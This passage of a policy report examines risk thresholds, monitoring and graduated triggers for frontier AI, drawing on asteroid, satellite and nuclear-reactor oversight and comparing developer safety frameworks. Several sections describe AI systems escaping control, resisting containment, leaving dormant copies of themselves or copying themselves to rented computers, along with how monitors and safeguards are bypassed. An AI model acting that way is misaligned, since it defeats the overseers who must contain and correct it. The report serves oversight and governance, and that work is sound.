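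The rule worked less well for gathering early evidence. Radar could have measured the orbit very precisely, but the last chance to use the only suitable instrument still operating was around 29 December. NASA's planetary defence office learned on 31 December that the asteroid had reached the lowest warning level. NASA and its partners have since tried out earlier alerts. The trigger for collecting evidence should be lower when the evidence will soon disappear. For example, an AI developer that normally deletes usage records after a month should save them at the first sign of misuse.

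The rule also covered only impacts on Earth. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gave a 1.7% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon, and Borzych reports that the chance had risen to 4.3% by June. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts. Similarly, a developer whose rule covers only cyberattacks on banks could have no obligation to act as the chance of an attack on hospitals rises.

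Asteroids are an unusually favourable case because they follow known physical laws and warnings do not affect their paths. Three centres independently estimated the impact probability, and their peak estimates, which ranged from 2.3% to 3.1%, were all above the threshold. Estimates of AI misuse may differ far more and may never settle, so a rule for AI can't rely on a few weeks of waiting to resolve the uncertainty.

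### Testing the same model again and again

Astronomers can update an asteroid estimate as often as they like because each new estimate includes the earlier observations. But when a developer repeats a test and judges each result separately, a false alarm becomes more likely. If a test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 46%, with monthly tests and 93% with weekly tests.

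One solution is to divide the 5% among the tests. With twelve tests a year, each could have a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. The total would stay below 5%, but each test would miss dangerous models more often, and the developer would have to know in advance how many tests it would run.

A sequential monitor avoids this by keeping a running score. Suppose a safeguard should fail in no more than 1% of attempts to bypass it, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 3%. The score starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 3, because failures are three times as likely at the higher rate. Each success multiplies it by 97 ÷ 99, or about 0.98. The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, which would happen after three failures in the first 17 attempts or four in the first 72.

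If the true failure rate is 1% or less, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring goes on. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. The method is slow, however. If the failure rate rises to 3%, it takes more than 200 attempts on average to detect the change. The method also assumes that the attempts are independent, which is no longer true once attackers share a working trick.

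Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a monitor of this type that combines a small number of true labels with many synthetic ones, so that people do not have to check every output. They object that an alarm from such monitors shows that risk has crossed a threshold but not where the risk comes from. Their own system tries to estimate how much of the risk comes from a model's data, hardware and algorithms, although they accept that behaviour alone may not identify the source. Any such monitor needs frequent signals, so it could track failed safeguards or blocked requests but not billion-dollar attacks.

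Repeated testing can also let a dangerous model pass. If a test catches a dangerous model 80% of the time and the developer keeps retesting until the model passes, the model has a 67% chance of passing within five attempts. The rule should therefore count every test, including any the developer calls a trial run.

### Lifting an action

If the developer imposes and lifts a restriction at the same 1% threshold, small changes in the estimate could close and reopen access every month. Engineers commonly solve this problem, in thermostats for example, by setting different levels for switching on and off. The developer might restrict access at 1% and restore it only after two consecutive estimates below 0.7%. Both estimates have to assume that access is open again, as with any condition for lifting a restriction.

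The gap costs money because, at a true probability of 0.7%, restricting access costs $12 million a year more than it saves compared with monitoring, or $1 million a month. That is worth paying if it spares hospitals and software companies from rebuilding their systems each time the developer changes its mind. A wider gap would cost more. At a true probability of 0.25%, the unnecessary restriction costs $2.5 million a month.

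A period without an attack is weak evidence for lifting a restriction. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1%, there is a 99.75% chance that three months will pass without one. To lift the restriction, the developer needs evidence of a change, such as a new safeguard that withstands attacks or a defensive patch that most potential targets have installed.

Estimates should also expire, because attackers learn and models get new tools. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models with new evaluations, incidents and the results of simulated attacks. A suitable expiry date depends on how fast the risk is growing and how close it is to the next threshold:

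time to threshold = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(threshold ÷ current estimate)

If the risk doubles every six months, an estimate of 0.7% will reach 1% in about three months, so the developer should replace it before then. An estimate of 0.25% could last up to a year. Either estimate should expire early if the model changes in a major way. The rule also has to state what happens if no new estimate is ready in time. If the old permission continues, a developer that expects a higher estimate has a reason to postpone making it.

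### When nobody can make an estimate

Some risks have no usable estimate, so a rule needs a default for them. The default determines whether the developer has to show that the model is safe enough to release or somebody else has to show that it is too dangerous.

Satellite specialists disagree about whether to presume a collision or a miss. *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) describes two research teams that start by presuming a collision, so the evidence has to show that the satellites will miss. NASA presumes a miss and moves a satellite only if the computed probability of collision is above 1 in 10,000. When the data are too poor to trust, NASA does nothing by default.

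Hejduk and Snow defend this with several arguments. Almost all close approaches end in a miss. A manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the satellite's work and can go wrong, and with poor data nobody can be sure that it makes a collision less likely. Operators already face a large risk they can't avoid. In one simulation, low orbits contained about 300,000 objects big enough to disable a satellite, of which only about 25,000 were tracked. It would be odd to demand great sacrifices over one badly tracked object while accepting the danger from all the untracked ones. Hejduk and Snow also warn that if analysts add caution at every step, nobody can tell how cautious the final decision is.

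These arguments are weaker for frontier AI. The good record of earlier models is a reason to presume that a similar new model is safe, but it is weak evidence about a model with abilities that no earlier one had. Restricting access to vetted users normally reduces misuse even if nobody knows how large the risk is, whereas moving a satellite under the same uncertainty might put it in danger. The argument about unavoidable risk partly applies, since attackers may turn to a rival's model, but a developer can still control the risk its own model adds. The developer also has much better access to the evidence than outsiders do.

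A reasonable compromise is to presume a model safe until it reaches a capability threshold, and then to put the burden of proof on the developer. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also recommends erring on the side of safety and having developers affirmatively show that their models are safe. OpenAI applied a similar default when it paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical level of ability.

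The default does not have to be the strictest action. One way to choose it without probabilities is to compare each action's worst regret, meaning the most it could cost beyond the best choice in hindsight. Suppose experts in the invented example can say only that the yearly probability is between 0 and 20%. The worst regret is $445 million for withholding the model (if the risk is zero), $400 million for restricted access (if the risk is 20%), and more than $1 billion each for monitoring and doing nothing, so restricted access is the safest default by this measure. But if the experts raised the upper end of their range to 25%, the worst regret for restricted access would rise to $600 million and withholding would become the default. Somebody therefore still has to justify the upper end of the range.

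The developer also needs a realistic way to meet its burden of proof. Demanding proof that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below 1 in a billion would amount to a ban. The rule could instead require specified tests, an independent check of the results and a period of limited release without serious misuse. A developer that has not run the tests would stay under the restriction. Once it has run them, it could get a decision based on the results even if it still can't produce a probability.

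## Which actions should follow at each level, and how automatically?

A developer whose risk estimate is too high has many options short of withholding the model. Different actions affect different parts of the risk, so the developer has to know which part an action changes to predict how much it will lower the estimate.

In the example with 20 criminal groups, a group adds to the risk if it tries to use the model, gets the model's help, and then succeeds where it would otherwise have failed. If the model scores 80% on the simulated break-ins and has no safeguards, the groups together add about 200 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack, twenty times what the opening rule allows.

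### What each action changes

The table lists nine actions, starting with the cheapest and easiest to reverse. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers.

| Action | What it changes in the risk model | How to measure the effect |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent testing | Only the accuracy of the estimate | How much sooner testers notice a new ability |
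| Closer monitoring of use | How long a group can use the model before losing its account | Share of staged misuse that the monitors catch, and how fast |
| Safeguards in the model | Share of groups that get help | Share of hired attackers who fail to get help |
| Vetted access | Number of groups that can reach the model | Share of test applicants with false identities who get in |
| Limits on tools or autonomy | How much the model's help improves a group's chances | Score on the same break-ins with and without the limits |
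| Tighter security of weights | Chance that a group steals the model | How often professional teams hired to steal it succeed |
| Delayed release | When groups get access, and how strong the defences are by then | Share of known flaws that likely targets fix during the delay |
| Withdrawal | Number of groups that still have access | Copies still in use, and attackers who move to a rival's model |
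| Paused training | Abilities of the next model | Hard to measure, because nobody sees the model that training would have produced |

The order is only rough. Better security for model weights can cost a developer a great deal without users noticing, and a limit on tools may hurt a software company more than an identity check would.

More frequent testing doesn't make an attack less likely, so a rule that responds to a high risk estimate with more tests also has to specify which actions follow from the results. Delaying a release lowers the risk during the delay, but the risk on release day is unchanged unless someone has used the time to improve the safeguards or fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. Pausing training doesn't reduce the risk from models that people already use.

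When actions change different parts of the risk model, their effects multiply. In the example, suppose that removing some of the AI model's tools lowers its score from 80% to 60%. This cuts the added risk per group from 10 to 2 in 10,000, and the total from 200 to 40 in 10,000. If safeguards then stop three in four groups, the total falls to 10 in 10,000, just within the limit.

Actions that change the same part may overlap. Suppose the safeguards turn out to stop only half the groups, so the total risk is 20 in 10,000. Adding vetting that also keeps out half the groups would lower the risk to 10 in 10,000 only if it stopped half of those that get past the safeguards. It may stop fewer, because a careless group is likely to fail at both obstacles and a skilled group may get past both. If vetting and safeguards stop the same ten groups, the other ten remain and the risk is still 20 in 10,000.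 The developer can find out how much the two overlap only by testing both on the same attackers.

None of these limits apply to a group that steals the weights. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody steals and publishes them early in the year, and that all 20 groups then use the model without restrictions. This adds 5% × 200 in 10,000 = 10 in 10,000 to the risk, which would use up the whole limit even if every other safeguard were perfect.

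### Why the early steps have to start early

Several thresholds with increasingly strict responses are better than a single threshold for stopping, because under the cost formula, monitoring, restricting access and withholding the model become worthwhile at very different probabilities. Graduated responses are also easier to apply honestly. If a result just above a single threshold halts a product, the company has reason to contest any result near it. The company has much less reason to contest a result that leads only to a month of closer monitoring. That monitoring may also show whether criminals are trying to use the model at all, which would improve the next estimate.

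Some steps take so long that they have to begin well below the limit. If the risk grows at a steady rate, the formula for when an estimate should expire also gives the level at which the developer should start:

starting level = limit ÷ 2<sup>(time needed ÷ doubling time)</sup>

Suppose the developer needs nine months to secure its weights and should be ready when the risk estimate reaches 10 in 10,000. If the risk doubles every six months, the developer should start when the estimate is about 3.5 in 10,000. If the risk doubles every four months, the developer should start at about 2.1 in 10,000.

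Risk also rises in jumps, because each new model may be much more capable than the last. In the example, an increase in score from 60% to 80% multiplies the added risk by five. If the developer thinks the next training run could produce such an increase, it needs the stronger security before the run ends, since a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Caputo and colleagues want developers to assign a model to a risk tier before its main training run, based on its expected abilities, and to repeat this at set points, including after release.

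The rule should require the developer to go straight to the step on the ladder that matches the current risk estimate, even if this means skipping several others. Otherwise, the developer could try every mild action in turn while the risk is already far above the limit.

### Act, estimate again, then proceed or move up

After taking an action, the developer measures its effect and re-estimates the residual risk. If that risk is within the limit, the release can go ahead. If not, the developer moves up the ladder and repeats these steps, keeping the stricter access conditions in place until the process is complete.

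The second estimate matters because a required safeguard may not work as well as its designers hoped. Caputo and colleagues distinguish mitigations that apply to every system in a tier from those meant to move a system into a lower tier. A developer could install every safeguard its tier requires and find that they stop half the groups instead of three-quarters, which leaves the risk too high. Under the memo's approach, developers would not deploy a system whose risk is still unacceptable after mitigation.

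The same loop applies in an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes two steps for responding to an AI system that has begun to operate outside anyone's control. Responders first contain the system by cutting off what it needs to run, such as data centres, networks or power. They then remove the threat before relaxing the containment, because relaxing it earlier would recreate the original conditions. Removing the threat could be simple if several systems had merely fallen into a harmful pattern of interaction, but it would be much harder if a system had left dormant copies of itself on other devices.

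Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor use, vet users or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards and add their own tools. It therefore has to judge the release by the highest risk the model could plausibly pose later. In the example, a model that scores 40% adds 10 in 10,000 without any safeguards, which is within the limit. If better tools later raise its score to 60%, it adds 40 in 10,000, and the developer can respond by adding safeguards only if it hasn't published the weights. Offering access through its own servers first would let the developer learn about misuse while it can still respond.

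### How the US oversees nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a ladder of this kind since 2000. Inspectors look for faults at each plant, and the owner submits nearly two dozen performance indicators, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), a report from the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear. The NRC gives each fault a colour based on its importance to safety. For many faults, the colour depends on the estimated increase in core damage frequency, roughly the yearly chance that the reactor's fuel overheats and is seriously damaged. The original bands for this increase each span a factor of ten.

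| Colour | Safety significance | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | less than 1 in a million |
| White | Low | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Moderate | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | High | more than 1 in 10,000 |

Some nuclear plant equipment does little to prevent core damage but helps to keep radioactive material inside afterwards. The NRC's *Basis Document for Large Early Release Frequency (LERF) Significance Determination Process (SDP)* (2002) therefore proposed a companion method that rates faults by how much they raise the chance of a large early release. An AI developer that rates every weakness by its effect on one step of an attack would similarly underrate weaknesses that matter mainly at other steps.

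The NRC analyses some faults in more depth than others. In an early version of the procedure, inspectors and their supervisors made the first estimates. According to the NRC, a risk analyst then confirmed or changed any result that was controversial, close to white, or potentially white or worse. This focused the analysts' time on results that could change the regulator's response.

The colours of the faults and indicators together place a reactor in one of five columns of an "action matrix". The names below come from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). A "cornerstone" is one area of safety, such as security.

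| Column | Name | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Licensee Response | The owner fixes the problems, and the NRC carries out its normal inspections |
| 2 | Regulatory Response | The NRC's regional office adds scrutiny |
| 3 | Degraded Performance | The NRC's regional office adds scrutiny |
| 4 | Multiple/Repetitive Degraded Cornerstone | The agency's headquarters gives the plant heightened attention |
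| 5 | Unacceptable Performance | The agency's headquarters gives the plant heightened attention |

The possible responses range from extra inspections and meetings with the owner's managers to an order to shut down the plant.

Two details of the NRC manual would be useful in a rule for AI. If an indicator returns to green before the NRC has finished the resulting extra inspection, the NRC can keep the extra oversight in place by issuing a finding of the original colour, which counts until the inspection is complete. The NRC also looks for patterns among minor faults. If inspectors record at least 20 findings related to human performance in an assessment period, the NRC follows them up as a theme. Likewise, 20 small departures from a developer's testing procedure should worry its managers even if each was harmless.

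The threshold can also change over time. In the NRC (2007) version of the manual, a cornerstone was degraded if it had two white inputs or one yellow. The 2026 version mentions only the one yellow input. There may be good reasons for the change, but anyone comparing a plant's 2007 and 2026 records has to know about it.

Severe accidents would be rare even without the matrix, so its effect on reactor safety is hard to measure. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), an advocacy group, describes one case in which the pressure seems to have worked. When a plant in Arizona first showed signs of decline, its owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. The plant moved to a worse column, and the extra inspections found more such events. As its reactors dropped through two further columns, the owner replaced the plant's senior management. If the only trigger had been a shutdown threshold,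 the owner could have kept disputing findings one at a time until the plant reached it.

The same organisation's figures for other plants are less encouraging. One reactor at Oconee in South Carolina spent 67.5% of the quarters reviewed outside column 1, and the Cooper reactor in Nebraska spent 65%. The NRC may have caught problems early and kept watching until the owners solved them, or the extra inspections may have been too mild to make the owners solve them for good. A rule for AI could guard against the second possibility by limiting how long a developer may stay at one level before it has to move up.

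An AI developer can copy the matrix's columns more easily than the numbers, because a neural network has no components with known failure rates. But the matrix combines risk estimates with simpler indicators, so a wrong estimate need not determine the response by itself.

### Automatic, presumptive and advisory triggers

An automatic trigger starts an action without anyone deciding to take it. With a presumptive trigger, the action follows unless a named person decides otherwise and gives reasons. An advisory trigger only alerts someone to the estimate, and that person chooses what to do.

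The NRC's action matrix sets a default response for each column. Staff can depart from it, but the agency's Executive Director for Operations has to approve every departure and inform the commissioners. The NRC also publishes the departures with its reasons. In April 2010, for example, the Executive Director approved more oversight of the San Onofre plant in California than its column called for. A trigger is also of little use if nobody has time to carry out the action. Another departure arose because a plant was ready for its extra inspection when the site was very busy and the regional inspectors had too much other work, and a misreading of the manual had added to the confusion.

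Reactors also shut down automatically in an emergency, and stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall too fast. Gruetzemacher recommends similar circuit-breakers for accidental loss of control, for example when many AI systems interact too quickly for people to supervise them. Cutting the connection between the systems should stop the harmful pattern. An AI system that deliberately resists control would adapt to a fixed response, so for that case Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of increasingly strong measures, each of which people have to authorise.

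Responders may not know for hours whether a loss of control is accidental or deliberate. It would make sense to isolate the system automatically in either case and leave the later steps to people. The mildest measures on both of Gruetzemacher's lists involve isolating the affected systems. The most severe measures against a hostile system should never be automatic, because they include shutting down power and other critical infrastructure, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something even worse.

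Automatic triggers are best suited to actions that are quick, cheap and easy to undo. Suppose nine out of ten alarms about an AI agent are false, a pause costs $10,000, and a real incident does $1 million in damage before a person can respond. Pausing the agent at every alarm would cost $100,000 per ten alarms and prevent $1 million in damage. Withdrawing the whole model instead, at $20 million each time, would cost $200 million to prevent the same damage. Automatic withdrawal would also let a rival or vandal take the model offline by setting off the alarm on purpose.

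Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, goes further and proposes that public bodies automatically tighten access, start an independent review, add human oversight or suspend the system when certain capabilities, incidents or signs of misuse appear. The proposal also classifies uses partly by whether errors can be reversed, which could help an agency decide where to allow automation. For example, a tax office can correct a wrong letter, but wrongly suspending a benefit may leave someone unable to pay the rent. Xavier has not tested the framework.

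### CENTRY, a design for automatic regulation

CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju's monitor designed to trace risk to an AI system's data, hardware or model, would also change the system automatically. It uses only the system's inputs and outputs. It predicts the next exchange, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates a rating between 0 and 1 for each of the three sources. When a rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY can block a data source, reduce computing power, turn off tools or require a person to approve risky actions.

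The paper illustrates this with an invented assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When a clinician asks about taking two drugs together, the assistant answers that no special review is needed. CENTRY had predicted a more cautious answer with 96% probability. It identifies the assistant's data as the likely problem, with a rating of 0.977 against a limit of 0.3. The other two ratings are well below their limits. A rating above 0.9 triggers the strictest of three responses. The assistant loses access to a source of doubtful origin, and two approved sources must agree before it can give a confident answer. CENTRY then predicts that the data rating will fall to about 0.02.

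Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers or calculated them from numbers they chose. The example shows how the parts of CENTRY fit together, but CENTRY never establishes whether the assistant's answer was wrong. The rating of 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable, which stands for the risk from the data, is above zero, not a 97.7% chance of harm. The fall to 0.02 is a forecast by the same model that chose the response, so it can't replace a new measurement.

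The paper also contains 28 theorems, which hold only under stated assumptions. One proves that a higher rating never leads to a weaker response, provided that the responses are ranked by strength and the rule assigns stronger ones to higher ratings. This property is sensible, but it follows almost directly from how the rule is written. The theorem doesn't show that stronger responses reduce risk more, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that a response that looks stronger may not work.

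Another theorem gives a probability that all three risks stay within their limits for a chosen number of steps. Suppose an operator wants this probability to be at least 95% over the next 30 steps. If the operator divides the remaining 5% equally among three risks and 30 steps, each gets 5% ÷ 90, or about 1 in 1,800. CENTRY's estimate of the chance that a risk exceeds its limit at a given step must be below this figure, even after allowing for error in the estimate. If the estimates could be too low by more than 1 in 1,800, the theorem offers no guarantee. Nobody has shown that risk estimates for AI are anywhere near that accurate.

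Banerjee and Raju say that they have not yet tested CENTRY on large AI systems or benchmark datasets, so there is no evidence that it works in practice. They propose several tests, such as deliberately degrading one component to see whether the right rating rises. If CENTRY passed them, it would be most useful for frequent problems and reversible responses. When all three ratings are only moderately high, they suggest a response that takes few resources, such as keeping more detailed logs.

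### Binding rules or informed judgement?

The main argument for binding rules is that decision-makers face pressure before a launch, which is also the reason to fix a rule in advance. A binding rule also lets users prepare for a restriction. The NRC gives similar reasons for its action matrix, which it designed to make its responses objective, predictable and transparent. Before the matrix, senior managers assessed plants at a regular meeting. The meeting that replaced it mainly oversees the process and approves the most serious responses.

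The case for judgement is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. The space agencies were right to wait before recommending a mission to asteroid 2024 YR4, although it had met their thresholds. A rule can also be too lenient, as the NRC evidently thought at San Onofre. And if a rule is binding, any error in the risk estimate directly affects the decision. Estimates of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of ten.

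Careful judgement also takes time. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) says that its method of rating faults should be objective, open and timely, among other qualities. These qualities can conflict, because an open debate about whether a fault is white or yellow delays the response. The danger may grow during the debate, so a rule should apply the stricter response until the debate ends.

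Presumptive triggers are the best choice for most of the costly steps, such as vetted access, delayed release, withdrawal and paused training. They keep the main advantage of a binding rule, because the developer must act unless someone takes responsibility for not acting, but they allow exceptions when the rule is clearly wrong. The NRC requires the same approval for departures in either direction, but a rule for AI should make stricter departures easier than lenient ones, since commercial pressure mostly pushes towards leniency. A lenient departure should need written reasons, approval from someone who is not responsible for the launch, and an expiry date. The manual for the action matrix also states that nothing in it prevents the NRC from taking other necessary action, and a rule for AI should include a similar clause to make clear that the required response is only a minimum.

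### Preparing to respond without a forecast

Some actions require powers that no developer has. If a model copied itself to rented computers in another country, for example, someone would need the legal power to make the computers' owner switch them off. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should build up such powers without first trying to predict which threat will come.

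They mainly object to planning that ranks threats by likelihood and impact and then prepares for the worst ones. Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the disease, as they did with COVID-19. The UK's national risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. New risks from AI are easy to exclude on these grounds because nobody can estimate them well. Governments may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which can block a joint response.

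Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with scenarios covering four classes of threat: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control and concentration of power. Within each class, they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm is intended, giving eight combinations. This variety is meant to avoid the bias of an American planning exercise in which 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism. Raters then identify what a government would have to be able to do in each scenario, such as contain a model already in use. They judge whether each ability applies, whether the government could use it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do to others.

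A government can then choose a priority without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. It might favour abilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, or abilities that would stop a crisis outright. In a pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most of these priorities. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. Preparation seemed more urgent for loss of control than for biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing institutions could already do some of what is needed.

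The pilot is too small to support a ranking. Mengesha and colleagues rated only 13 of the 65 government abilities they had listed, each at most twice, and say their results are tentative. The method also relies on an unstated judgement about likelihood. If every scenario counts equally, a far-fetched one has as much influence as a plausible one, and adding more scenarios of one kind changes the result. The team reduces this problem by fixing the features in advance, and a government could add weights if it trusted its forecasts.

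A government still needs triggers, because this kind of planning doesn't establish when to use its powers. But the planning can show whether a response is feasible. For example, a government that intends to contain a dangerous model within a day can rehearse now and find out whether it knows which company to call and whether that company would have to obey.

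## What do company policies and laws now require?

Frontier model developers wrote most of the triggers that now apply to them. Lawmakers in the EU and some US states mainly require developers to publish and follow such triggers, and let the developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Four company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all tie safeguards to what a model can do, and none of them names a probability of harm at which it has to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* are both in their second version.

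| Developer | What it measures | Level | Action | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical and biological weapons, opportunities for the model to commit sabotage, automation of research | For example, the model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Maintain filters, vetted access and security at least as strong as today's, and report on the risk | No number. Users should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm |
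| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement abilities | High: significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. Critical: creates a new kind of risk | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No number. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Meta | Contribution to cyber, chemical, biological and loss-of-control scenarios | High: release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Critical: further development could do so, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | High: release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Critical: the same, and develop further only if the risk is acceptable | No number. A risk whose likelihood nobody can bound may count as Critical |
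| Google DeepMind | Abilities in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | For example, enough help with major cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Tighter security, and a reviewed safety argument before release | No number, although expected harm depends on one |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because it refers to expected harm as well as what a model can do. For example, a model that raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack by 0.4 percentage points adds $4 million a year in expected harm. But the framework sets no limit on expected harm, so the company's staff still have to judge whether $4 million is too much.

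Meta starts from outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that would enable them. Some of its levels are fairly concrete, with one scenario involving a model that automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need at least a month to find. Meta can also classify a model as Critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario by introducing new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity current methods can't bound.

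Meta's policy on Critical models is less strict than it used to be. The first version, from 2025, called for Meta to stop developing such a model. Now the company may continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it does not quantify. Meta also promises to protect a Critical model's weights only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, decides whether to approve a release.

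OpenAI describes its capability levels in more detail than its safeguards. A model is at the High level for cybersecurity if it can carry out an entire attack on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter to attackers. One sign of the Critical level for AI self-improvement is that models improve by a generation in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

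For each release, OpenAI's staff choose the safeguards, how to measure them and how effective they must be. This resembles the pairs of risk and control indicators that Campos and colleagues propose, except that OpenAI doesn't have to derive the required effectiveness from a risk tolerance. In the example with 20 criminal groups, a model that scores 80% needs safeguards that stop 95% of the groups. Under OpenAI's framework, stopping 75% would also be acceptable if the company judged that this sufficiently minimized the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

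OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions prevent two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their requirements below each other's, but the least careful developer can still determine how low everyone else's requirements go.

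### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026), but it does not appear to have issued the new version yet. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to place Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI had planned a different order. In the 2025 text, the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and it left that level's safeguards unspecified. A trigger with no prepared response is weak, because the company has to design the response after a model has already reached the threshold.

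*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has introduced one new rule before finishing the rewrite. The company now requires automatic monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as its model Sol. The monitors check every token, or fragment of text, and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. The rule ties a clear capability level to a clear action, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely harm is.

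### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the 2023 policy in those terms. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to pause, whatever its competitors did.

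The company dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Its main reason, given in the policy itself, is that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, Anthropic argues, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

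Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past. Anthropic itself plans to extend its current protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. A model can therefore cross a threshold without Anthropic being obliged to do everything it recommends for such models.

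A firmer commitment to delay remains, but it applies only if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model.
- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. It also has commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following its industry recommendations.

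"Highly capable" is a demanding condition, and a model could help people make biological weapons long before meeting it. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress must have doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, developers would make two such years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

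Anthropic's argument is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example where attackers could switch to a rival's model, one developer acting alone prevented too little harm to justify withholding its own model, even though both developers would have gained by acting together. Promising to pause if others do is a reasonable response. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions are met. In a close race, no company has clear evidence of a lead, so the commitment to delay is least likely to apply when competition is strongest. Outsiders would also find this commitment much harder to check than the old promise.

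Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and version 3.1 of its policy made this explicit (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes). It did so in November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security or safety risk had prompted the delay.

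Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. This trigger is simple because the wait starts when training ends and requires no estimates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed, which may lead to more triggers.

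Anthropic has replaced its old promise with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, it must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must approve the report. These requirements reduce the danger of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each model looks acceptable compared with the previous one, because the company has to admit when the total risk is high. Anthropic writes in its log that the reports "quantify risk", but the policy doesn't require them to include a probability.

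### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

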